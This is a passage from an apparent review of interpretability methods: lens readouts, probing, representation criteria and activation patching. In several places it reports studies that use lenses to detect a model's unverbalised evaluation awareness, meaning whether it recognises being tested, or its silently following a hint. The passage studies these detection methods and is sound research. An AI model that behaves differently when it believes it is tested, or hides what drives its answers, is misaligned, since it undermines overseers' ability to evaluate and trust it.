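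The follow-up checks are more useful for judging high scores in general. One examined the head start that GPT-2's last normalisation gives each token whatever the prompt. Across a sample of 300,000 tokens, the size of this head start had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it worsened the median rank of the correct token at the lowest layer from 43 to 910 with the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the J-lens. A random ordering of the vocabulary would put the correct token at around 25,000. Most of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer came from favouring common tokens, which are often correct.

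The author then set all but the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix to zero, and the J-lens won at 7 of the 11 layers. However, its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. The remaining entries came from two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. The lens now returned nearly the same common tokens for every prompt, which raised its score on the test.

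The result also depended on which positions went into the average. Hidden states at the start of a text can be extremely large, so Nanda's team left out the first four positions when it computed its lens for Qwen. This setting hardly mattered in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in GPT-2, leaving out the first 16 positions improved the J-lens's typical rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. The J-lens still lost at every layer.

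A simple remedy for tokens that do well everywhere is to subtract each token's usual score. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, needed this when they extended the J-lens to models that also process images. The same tokens topped the list for different pictures, with the name of the pictured object far below. They averaged the hidden states from a set of ordinary photographs and subtracted this average, μ, before applying the lens. Leaving normalisation aside, the new score is

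w · (h − μ) = w · h − w · μ

The last term is the token's average score over the photographs, so subtracting it brings a comma that always scores 9 down to zero. Scores for tokens with long vectors would still vary more than scores for other tokens. Also dividing each token's score by how much it usually varies could correct this.

Comparing a word with unrelated words doesn't fully correct for its baseline score. To measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being tested, Gurnee and colleagues took the average log-probability that the J-lens gave to "fictional" and "simulation", and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". This removes anything that raises all words equally, but not any tendency for "fictional" to score higher than other words regardless of the text. Real conversations and coding sessions scored about 1, so a score of 1 on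 a test would not be a sign of recognition. Of 16 sets of test transcripts, 12 scored higher than the coding sessions and 10 scored higher than the conversations.

Shuffling positions tests the readout as a whole. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the top word at one position was also the top word a few positions later, and compared this with the rate after shuffling the positions. A comma that ranks first at every position still does so after shuffling, so it doesn't add to the difference between the two rates. The rate was no higher than in the shuffled version in the early layers, but clearly higher in the middle layers. The top words in the middle layers therefore reflect something that continues through a stretch of text, although the test can't confirm that any single word is right.

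### Words the model is about to write

The J-lens also covers later words, so a word the model is about to write should score highly. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) makes this precise by deriving the J-lens as an expectation over anticipated outputs. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" scored highly just before the model wrote "Soccer". We learn little more from this score alone than from the output itself. The problem is worse for the tuned lens, which skips ahead to the output.

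For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues leave out the last few layers, where the readout turns into a next-token prediction, when they look for intermediate steps. They acknowledge that they chose the boundary somewhat after the fact and that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers too. A better safeguard is to use prompts for which the relevant word is not the answer, such as the question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Even then, the model might write "8" and continue with "because spiders have eight legs". A tendency to write "spider" after the answer could raise the word's score even if the model didn't use the concept to find the number.

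A word can score highly on the J-lens because the model is likely to write it soon, and checking the model's next-token predictions at the same position only partly rules this out. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 described its stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words at 58% of the combinations of position and layer examined, and words of this kind were much less common among its next-token predictions. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the readings don't merely reflect what the model is writing. However, a text about one's own thoughts is likely to use the word "thinking" before long, and the J-lens takes later positions into account. A stricter control would generate several continuations from each position and exclude the cases in which the word soon appears.

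If a word scores highly even when the model is unlikely to write it soon, anticipation is a poor explanation for the score. But a high score for a word the model will soon write doesn't show that the model is only anticipating it, because the model can also be using the word already. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens showed "fight", which the model wrote at the end of the next line. "Fight" could be a plan that shapes the words in between or just an early guess at the rhyme, and the score is the same in both cases.

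### Finding a fitting word by looking long enough

A lens produces a ranked list of words for every layer and position, so a text of 50 tokens and a model with 25 layers give 1,250 lists, whose top tens contain 12,500 entries. If these entries were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, a given word would have about a 22% chance of appearing at least once. A reader who accepted any of 20 words as a sign of deception would find about five matches on average. The true numbers will differ because real lists are not random and neighbouring lists repeat each other. Real lists also contain more words related to the text, which makes a fitting word easier to find.

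Readers are likely to remember the striking lists of top words and skip the others. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of the top words at some positions and layers. They don't know whether the cause is noise, concepts without a single-token name or content they fail to recognise. They also haven't measured how often this happens, so their published examples show that the lens can produce meaningful lists, but not how often it does.

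The choice of layer can also change how a word list is interpreted. In a discussion of Anthropic's summary, one commenter objected to reading "absolutely" in a J-lens list as a "yes", since it could equally begin "absolutely not". The commenter went through layers 18 to 63 and found expressions of disbelief first, then words of denial, then adverbs such as "absolutely" and "honestly". The last group alone would suggest agreement.

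The remedy is to decide in advance which words, layers and positions count. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words for falsehood and error. It counted how many of them were in the top ten at every layer the lens covered and every token the model generated, then averaged the counts, so a striking top ten at one layer and token has little effect on the result. The choice of words still matters a lot, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found when it used J-lens scores to predict whether a model would produce a marker in its response. Success was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen response with the marker scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Anthropic's readout reached a median of 0.531 over four benchmarks, and a comparison based on a longer word list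 reached 0.717. Reporting the best of several lists overstates how well the lens works, so the final list needs a test on new data.

Researchers can estimate the number of chance hits by looking for words that should be absent. For the two-hop prompts, they could search each readout for the intermediates of the other prompts, again counting a hit at any layer. If "spider" appeared for 60% of the spider prompts and 50% of the prompts about planets, the 60% would be little evidence that the model represents the concept. Chance can also explain a difference between two lenses. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of a 7-billion-parameter model called Minerva, compared the J-lens with the logit lens. In the early layers, only the J-lens succeeded on six prompts and only the logit lens on four, a difference the study treats as noise. In the middle layers, the lenses differed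 on four prompts, and the J-lens succeeded on all four. This is still weak evidence that the J-lens is better, since two equally good lenses would give this result one time in sixteen.

A commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports testing, with criteria fixed beforehand, whether the J-lens could detect when a Qwen model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, while a method that only counted words in the transcript scored 0.690, and the difference was smaller than the preset margin. On control prompts without hints, the lens scored 0.591. The commenter regards this as chance level, but the reported range of 0.532 to 0.659 is entirely above 0.5, the score for guessing on the usual measure. The lens picked up something related to the hidden behaviour, but the test did not show that it revealed more than the words of the transcript.

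## What must be shown before a concept counts as represented

In machine learning, people often call any hidden state a representation of the text that produced it. In this sense, the state for the spider prompt represents spiders, webs, legs and anything else someone could calculate from the sentence, so no experiment could show that a concept was missing. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for internal states that help explain how a system performs a task. People who conclude from "spider" in a lens readout that the model represents spiders usually mean something closer to this narrower sense.

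### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets three conditions for saying that a model's hidden states represent a property: the states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for a state to misrepresent the property. Harding regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition, and proposes a test for each.

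The test for information is a probe. The amount of information that hidden states h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a successful probe gives a minimum for the information. If half the prompts in a set involve spiders, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits on new prompts then shows that the states carry at least 0.7 bits about whether spiders are involved.

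This quantity is defined over a set of prompts. Harding points out that a single hidden state carries no information in this sense, because a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. Showing that the information condition is met therefore takes comparisons between prompts, like the one between the two Tylenol doses, rather than one striking word list.

To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher edits the hidden state so that probes predict that property less confidently, while their predictions about other properties stay nearly the same. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it uses the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both words close to 50%. If the edit instead produces "was"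 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the prediction may be worse, but the verb still agrees with a singular subject, so the edit must have disturbed something else. Similarly, in the spider prompt, the edit should shift probability from "8" to other plausible numbers of legs, not to unrelated words.

Harding illustrates error with an example in which BERT, an older Google language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher might suspect that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher would edit the hidden state so that probes classify the word as a noun, then check whether the model becomes more likely to accept the sentence. A state with no information about parts of speech would fail to represent them, which is different from representing them wrongly.

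*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) rejects the error condition, arguing that accuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly works for a driver who stays on them, and a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably go the wrong way. This is a good argument against blaming every failure on an incorrect representation. But Harding requires only that error be possible, and the condition suggests a useful experiment. If a model answered "6" to the spider prompt while the lens showed "beetle", changing "beetle" to "spider" should correct the answer.

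Yetman's other disagreement with Harding matters more for lenses. Harding's test is relative to one task, but Yetman thinks a representation, like a map, should help explain behaviour wherever the feature matters. He therefore requires that the model can use the information, that using it enables feature-related behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and that the state helps cause that behaviour. Suppose the "spider" direction affected answers about legs but not about silk or venom. By Harding's test, the model could still represent spiders for the task of counting legs. Lens users normally want Yetman's broader claim, because they interpret a given lens vector the same way on every prompt.

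### When the claim is about a belief

Showing that a model believes a dose is unsafe takes more evidence than a high rank for "unsafe" after a user reports an overdose. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for claims about a model's beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

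Accuracy requires the readout to be usually right about statements on which the model should have true beliefs. This alone is not enough, as their earlier work showed. Other researchers had trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and the probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. On negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had probably found something that accompanies truth in simple positive statements, rather than truth itself.

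The coherence standard addresses this failure by requiring a readout to give opposite labels to a statement and its negation, and the same label to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". But a readout of what most Westerners believe might also be coherent, so coherence doesn't show that a readout measures the model's own beliefs either.

Uniformity requires the same readout to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt this standard partly for practical reasons, since a readout that works only on the subjects used to build it can't be used to detect beliefs about anything else. They cite some weak evidence that current models don't meet the standard, because the direction that separates true from false statements about cities seems to depend on whether the statements contain a negation.

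Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. Changing a subject from singular to plural should change the verb, but the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing, since true beliefs are as useful for deceiving someone as for answering honestly. Researchers can still change the supposed representation of "true" into one of "false" and check whether the model gets worse at judging whether statements are true.

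Beliefs are also difficult to identify with a logit lens because the lens returns words, while beliefs concern whole statements. "Unsafe" could rank highly because the model has concluded that the dose is unsafe, because it has concluded that the dose is not unsafe, or because the user seems worried. A researcher would need prompts that distinguish these cases before calling the result a belief.

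### The case for a weaker standard

Researchers disagree about whether a system must use a representation for it to count as one. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes three notions of representation. In the loosest, a state represents whatever it carries information about. A stricter notion requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or to have a format that the system could use. The strictest requires the system to use the information. Baker and colleagues don't rank the three, because they think each suits different research.

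The best argument for settling for decodable information is that decodability marks a real step in processing. Signals leaving the retina contain the information about which object someone is looking at, but no simple decoder can extract it. At later stages of the visual system, a linear decoder can. The stages in between cannot have added information about the image, but they have made it easier to use. Similarly, the words of the spider prompt already determine the animal, and the middle layers put "spider" into a form that a dot product can detect.

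Decodability is also enough for some purposes. Engineers building a device that controls a robotic arm from brain activity can start from signals that correlate with an intended movement, even if those signals drive no muscle. A hypothesis about decodability is testable too, since a suitable decoder may fail to find the information. Evidence that a system uses a state does not always settle what the state represents. Decades ago, neuroscientists identified the representations that frogs use to detect prey, but Baker and colleagues report that researchers still debate their content and format.

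The main objection to treating information as sufficient for representation is that information is too easy to find. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are, but few people would say that it represents excitement in the way a map represents a city. Information also doesn't settle what is represented. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, so their activity correlates with edges, boundaries between objects and elements of texture. A logit-lens score for "spider" that also correlates with webs and eight-legged animals has the same problem. Requiring the information to be in a format the system can use rules out some candidates, but the system may still ignore information that a decoder can extract.

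Whether a concept is decodable also depends on the decoder. Oliver, in *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, treats "the model knows X" as shorthand for "a stated readout can recover X from the model's activations." A failed readout is weak evidence that the information is missing. Yetman compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult can too, but an adult may also succeed where the child fails.

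How much evidence is needed depends on how the logit-lens reading will be used. To pick out conversations for review, "unsafe" needs to appear reliably in the conversations that need review. The claim that the model gave a warning because it represented the danger is causal, and being able to decode the concept from the model's activations cannot support it.

### What probes taught

Researchers who worked with probes had to deal with this problem years before the J-lens existed. Their first difficulty was that a probe can score well by memorising. "Spider" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that recognises the word can store the right label without detecting anything about grammar. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this. They gave each word a random label, so that "spider" might always be a 3 and "web" always a 7, and trained a second probe to predict these labels.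 It could succeed only by memorising them. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

If a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy but the same kind of probe reaches 90% on random labels, the first result is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech, because a probe can score well by memorising labels. The logit lens and the J-lens have no labels to memorise, but a person who chooses the relevant words after seeing the readouts can introduce a similar error.

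Even high selectivity shows only that the information is there. Elazar and colleagues went a step further with amnesic probing, which removes a property from the hidden state and checks whether the model's performance changes. A probe first finds the direction v along which it can decode the property. If v has length 1, the edited state is

h′ = h − (v · h) v

The dot product of v and h′ is zero, so h′ has no component along v. A new probe may still find the property along other directions, which then have to be removed too. Removing anything from a hidden state can also do general damage. Harding describes how Elazar and colleagues compared their edit with one that projected the state into a random subspace of the same dimension. If the two edits did equal damage, the result would be no evidence that the model uses the property.

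A property may still have a role even if removing it leaves the model's answer unchanged. Yetman gives the example of a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. A model might likewise reach "8" both through "spider" and directly from "webs" and "legs", so that removing one route leaves the answer unchanged. Removing each route separately and then both together can reveal this.

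More recent work finds that decodability and the importance of a concept to prediction can also change differently during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied two small open models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 points in training. They trained probes for 12 properties, such as parts of speech and types of named entity, and took the directions each probe relied on. They then measured how sensitive the next-token loss was to small changes along those directions. With g for the gradient of the loss at one position and U for the probe's directions, the share of the sensitivity that falls along them is

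share = Σ |Uᵀg|² / Σ |g|²

The sums run over many text positions. Ten random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space would capture 0.5% on average. Wang and colleagues divided the observed share by this baseline, took the logarithm, and subtracted the same quantity for a control task with random labels.

Decodability and how much predictions depend on a concept did not rise and fall together during training. Selectivity, which measures decodability, usually rose throughout. Sensitivity, which measures dependence, first peaked before selectivity rose fastest for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. In the larger model, sensitivity for parts of speech peaked within the first 1,000 or so of 143,000 training steps and then declined, although it stayed above the control. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the loss depends on a concept at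 a given time. The decline doesn't show that the model stopped using parts of speech, because sensitivity is measured as a share and can also fall when the loss becomes more sensitive to other directions.

### Association, intervention and the single case

Some of the confusion over representation arises because people use the same words to ask different causal questions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort these questions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which has three rungs, association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

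An association claim might be that "spider" scores are higher on prompts about spiders, or on prompts that the model answers correctly. Lens scores and probes can establish such a claim with enough well-matched prompts, but they can't rule out a common cause, such as the word "webs" raising both the "spider" score and the probability of "8".

A claim about intervention describes how changing the hidden state affects the output. Researchers test it by deleting a direction, adding one, or replacing the whole state with one from another run (activation patching). The result is usually an average over a set of prompts. If changing the states at one layer alters how often a model refuses requests, Joshi and colleagues accept that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the experiment has found the mechanism of refusal or that the edit will work on new attempts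 to trick the model.

The counterfactual question is whether the model, having answered "8" to this one prompt, would have answered differently without "spider". An average over many prompts is not enough to answer it. If deleting "spider" changes the answer on 60 prompts out of 100, this prompt could be among the 60 or the other 40.

A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the edit to see what the model does when one particular vector replaces another. This is much easier with language models than with brains, and Yetman says that researchers effectively have a time machine. Joshi and colleagues are less optimistic, and consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Both positions make sense once the question is precise, because the rerun tests one specific edit, while people usually want to know what would have happened if the model had not represented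 spiders. Many different edits could stand for that. A researcher could delete the direction at one position or at all of them, or replace "spider" with "insect", and must also decide whether to keep information about webs. The result may depend on these choices, so explaining a single answer from the model requires an edit on that very prompt and a reason why the edit is a fair version of the concept's absence.

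Evidence of the right kind can still fit several concepts. If spiders are the only eight-legged animals in an experiment's prompts, an edit that changes the answers could have acted on the concept of a spider or the concept of an eight-legged animal. A prompt about scorpions, which also have eight legs, would help to separate the two. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, which a method can't recover separately if they always change together in the data.

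Such mismatches between claims and evidence seem common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That estimate depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes". They treat these verbs as open to a counterfactual reading, but some researchers may mean only that a probe can decode something. They attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

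### Distinct concepts and all-or-nothing concepts

None of these criteria requires a concept to be either present or absent, since a hidden state can extend any distance along a direction. Whether a concept has its own direction is a separate question from whether it switches on and off. Temperature might have a direction quite separate from every other, with hidden states varying smoothly along it from cold to hot. A model could also settle on exactly one of two countries while storing both along directions that overlap heavily.

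Gurnee and colleagues tested for switching by giving a model inputs that lay between two countries. An embedding is the vector with which the model represents a token before the first layer. They replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two:

e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

At α = 0 the input is country B, at α = 1 it is country A, and at α = 0.5 it is an equal blend, which no ordinary text would produce. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", each followed by the mixed name. For each pair and sentence, α was raised from 0 to 1 and the hidden state at the mixed name was recorded in every layer.

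They then measured how far each state had moved from the pure B state towards the pure A state. With h_B and h_A for those two states at the same layer, the measure can be written as

s = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

The measure s is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A, and doesn't involve the J-lens. In the early layers, s changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From around layer 38, about a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped from one to the other at a threshold value of α. The threshold differed between trials. Gurnee and colleagues therefore lined the trials up by their thresholds, because averaging unaligned trials could have made sudden jumps look gradual.

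The J-lens results were similar. A few layers into the network, the country's name began to rank highly for unmixed inputs, but not for ambiguous ones. By layer 38, one of the two names ranked highly even for the most ambiguous blends. On individual prompts, the states for these blends tended to end up closer to one country than the other instead of staying in the middle, which was especially clear in the part of the state along the J-lens directions.

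This is good evidence that the middle layers turn a graded input into something close to a choice. Because s doesn't depend on the lens, the switch can't be a product of how the lens ranks words. It is weaker evidence that concepts are discrete units, since a smooth function can look like a switch if it is steep enough. Take

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(α − 0.5)))

The formula is continuous whether k is 5 or 50. When k is 5, raising α from 0.45 to 0.55 moves s only from about 0.44 to 0.56. When k is 50, the same change moves s from about 0.08 to 0.92.

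The measure also captures only movement along the line between the two countries. A state with s close to 1 could still differ from the pure A state in other directions, for instance because it also encodes that the input is odd. Country names are a favourable case, because a sentence about where someone wants to travel usually calls for one place. Danger, politeness and confidence come in degrees, and it might be useful for a model to represent them that way.

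Gurnee and colleagues changed the input in this experiment, not the middle layers. The experiment shows that the mixture causes the state to settle on one country, but not that later layers rely on that country. To test that, a researcher would have to leave the input alone and change the state after it has settled.

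## Activation patching and what it locates

Researchers can test whether later layers rely on a hidden state by changing the state partway through a run while keeping the prompt the same. Replacing the state with random numbers would probably ruin the output regardless of what the state had contained. Activation patching instead replaces it with a state from another run of the same model, usually on a prompt that differs from the first in a single respect.

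### Three runs and a score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with an example. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model predicts "Paris", and the researcher saves its hidden states. In the contrasting run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the model predicts "Rome". In the patched run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower prompt. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the researcher measures how far the prediction has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

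Repeating the patched run for every layer and position shows where the difference between the two prompts matters. Researchers can also copy something smaller than a whole hidden state, such as the output of one attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Writing d for this difference, the normalised score is

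score = (d_patched − d_contrasting) / (d_clean − d_contrasting)

Suppose d is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the contrasting run and 2.5 in the patched run. Then

score = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

The copied state restored 75% of the effect, a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the copied state made no difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean run's preference for "Paris".

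In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) favor the logit difference over the other common measures. The difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" doesn't change when a component raises both equally, as one that detects that a city should come next might. Probabilities are harder to interpret, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Components that work against the right answer can also be harder to detect using probabilities. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests on GPT-2, the right answer had a probability of only 0.03 in the contrasting run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A harmful attention head showed up in the logit difference but not in the probability.

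The logit difference can also mislead. In the example above, a patch that only disrupted the computation might leave the model with no preference between the two cities. The logit difference would be 0 and the score 2/6, or 0.33, although the patch had restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately, to see whether the logit for "Paris" rose or the logit for "Rome" fell.

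Part of the map is predictable. Both prompts end in "in", so copying the state at the last position before the first layer changes nothing. Copying it after the last layer reproduces the clean prediction, because the model computes its prediction from that state alone. The layer where the score rises is informative, because by then the last position has received whatever distinguishes the two landmarks.

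### Sufficient and necessary states

Copying a state from the clean Eiffel Tower run into the contrasting Colosseum run tests whether that state is sufficient by itself to bring back "Paris". Copying in the other direction tests whether the original state is necessary for the model to answer "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising, and stress that the two can give very different results.

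Suppose a neuron raises the score of "8" only when one component supplies "spider" and another supplies the request for a number of legs. The contrasting prompt supplies neither. Replacing the "spider" component in the clean run removes the "8", so the component is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because copying it alone into the contrasting run has no effect while the request is missing.

The reverse holds if the model can produce "8" either through "spider" or directly from "webs" and "legs". Copying either signal into the contrasting run restores "8", so each is sufficient but not necessary. Patching in only one direction would miss both components in one of these two cases.

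An unchanged output is therefore hard to interpret. The relevant information may have been encoded elsewhere, and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives this explanation. The state may also contain the information but lack another state that it needs to affect the output, as in the first case. Later layers sometimes compensate for a replaced component, which makes the component look less necessary than it is.

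Restoring a single activation can recover a model's output even if that activation is only one step in the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", because the saved output already reflects what the head did. To detect the head's role, the researcher must also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one.

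### Choosing the contrast

Activation patching can trace only information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give several contrasts for the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Changing the landmark to the Louvre traces information about the landmark, and translating the prompt into Italian traces information about the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" traces which fact about the landmark the model retrieves. Each comparison misses components that respond in the same way to both prompts, even if they are important.

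Causal tracing, an early and influential version of the method, used random noise instead of a second prompt. In 2022, Meng and colleagues added noise to the vectors for a prompt's subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, until the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original values at one place after another. The effects of restoring them were concentrated in the neuron blocks of the early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that models retrieve facts there.

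Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on a large GPT-2 and compared adding noise with using a second prompt about a similar subject. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, and the clear peak around layer 16 was hardly visible with the second prompt. On some arithmetic tasks, however, the second prompt gave the sharper peak. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. In a smaller GPT-2, certain heads normally direct most of their attention to the name that is the right answer, but under noise they split it almost equally between two names. Zhang and Nanda don't regard the results with noise as illusory, but they recommend a second prompt wherever one is available.

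The original study also restored several neighbouring layers at once. In Zhang and Nanda's tests, this produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. A peak for a group of layers therefore measures their joint effect, and is weaker evidence about any one layer than it appears to be on the plot.

### What copying a whole state leaves open

Suppose the logit lens shows "spider" in the middle layers for the prompt about the animal that spins webs, and "ant" for a prompt about an animal that builds anthills. If copying the middle-layer state from the ant prompt into the spider prompt changes the answer from "8" to "6", then something in the state at that layer and position affects the answer. But "ant" may not be responsible, because the copy also includes whatever else the state contains about insects, anthills and six-legged animals, and perhaps the answer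 "6" itself.

Varying the source of the copied state can narrow this down. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, did this with multiple-choice questions that a small Gemma model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They copied the state at the last position from the successful run into the failing one. With a state from the same question, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With a state from a different question, it stayed at about 26%, roughly chance. The effect at layer 17 therefore depended on the content of the question and not just on a general signal from successful runs. That content could still be only the letter of the correct option, which the model was about to write.

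Researchers can also copy only part of a state or edit it along a single direction. This comes closer to testing the word itself, but it can mislead by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Patching one place at a time also leaves open how effects combine. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider two heads, the second of which depends on the first. Call their outputs a and b, and suppose that both are 0 in the clean run and that b normally follows a exactly. Two possible mechanisms are

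d = b

d = b + 5a(b − a)

Patching the first head to 1 makes both a and b equal to 1, while patching the second makes only b equal to 1. The logit difference is 1 in both experiments under either mechanism. The mechanisms give different results only when a is 1 and the researcher holds b at 0. The logit difference is then 0 under the first mechanism and −5 under the second. No experiment that patches a single head creates this situation.

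Kadu and colleagues found that, for a well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size. For this pair, then, measurements made on one head at a time still hold well when both are changed. They treat the finding as exploratory, and it may not hold for other pairs.

### English words in the middle of Llama 2

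The best-developed example of using patching to test a lens reading concerns language. Meta's open Llama 2 models were trained on text that was 89.7% English, but they also handle many other languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether the models do this by translating into English internally and then back.

In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" with the translation missing. In others, it had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so the logit lens could score both 花 and "flower" directly. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to predict the model's final output from earlier layers.

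In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose steeply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end. When the 80-layer version of the model translated into Chinese, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese from layer 71 onwards.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's middle layers contain concepts that belong to no particular language, and that English words lie closest to these concepts because the model was trained on so much English. They measured how closely the hidden states align with the vectors in the unembedding matrix. Until layer 70, the alignment was only about 20% of that for a typical token's own vector, and it then rose to about 30%. Much of the hidden state therefore lies in directions that barely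 affect the lens's output.

"Flower" scores highly on either account, so the logit lens can't distinguish between them. The score leaves open whether the model can use the concept separately from any language, and whether anything specifically English is involved.

### Changing the concept without the language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues addressed the first question by patching between pairs of translation prompts. In one pair, the first prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Using the 32-layer Llama 2, they copied the state at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs.

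| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

At layers 12 to 16, the copied state changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The natural explanation is that the last position already contained the instruction to write Italian, but the concept had not yet arrived from the word's position, so the later layers still retrieved "lemon". From layer 17, the copied state contained the concept as well.

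The order depends on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the concept appeared first in their study of factual recall in several languages.

This experiment leaves open whether the concept is independent of language, because the model could be storing "book" as a German word and translating it with a procedure specific to German and Italian. Dumas and colleagues therefore copied states at the position of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onward. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", so they had changed the concept and kept the language.

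They then replaced the single copied state with an average over five prompts, in which the word for "book" appeared in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If the state for each word is the sum of a shared concept and a part that depends on the language,

zᵢ = z_book + z_languageᵢ

then the average is

mean(z) = z_book + mean(z_language)

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would be a blend of five different things, and translation should suffer. Instead, the probability of the correct Chinese word increased. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such increase, so averaging alone doesn't explain it. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in models from several other families.

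One weakness is that Chinese was among the five languages, so the average included the word the model had to write. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by using no English source words and copying the averaged states into a prompt that asked for a definition in English. The model produced definitions about as good as those it gave when asked directly. The tests covered only simple concepts, mostly things one can picture, and not words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no simple equivalent in most languages.

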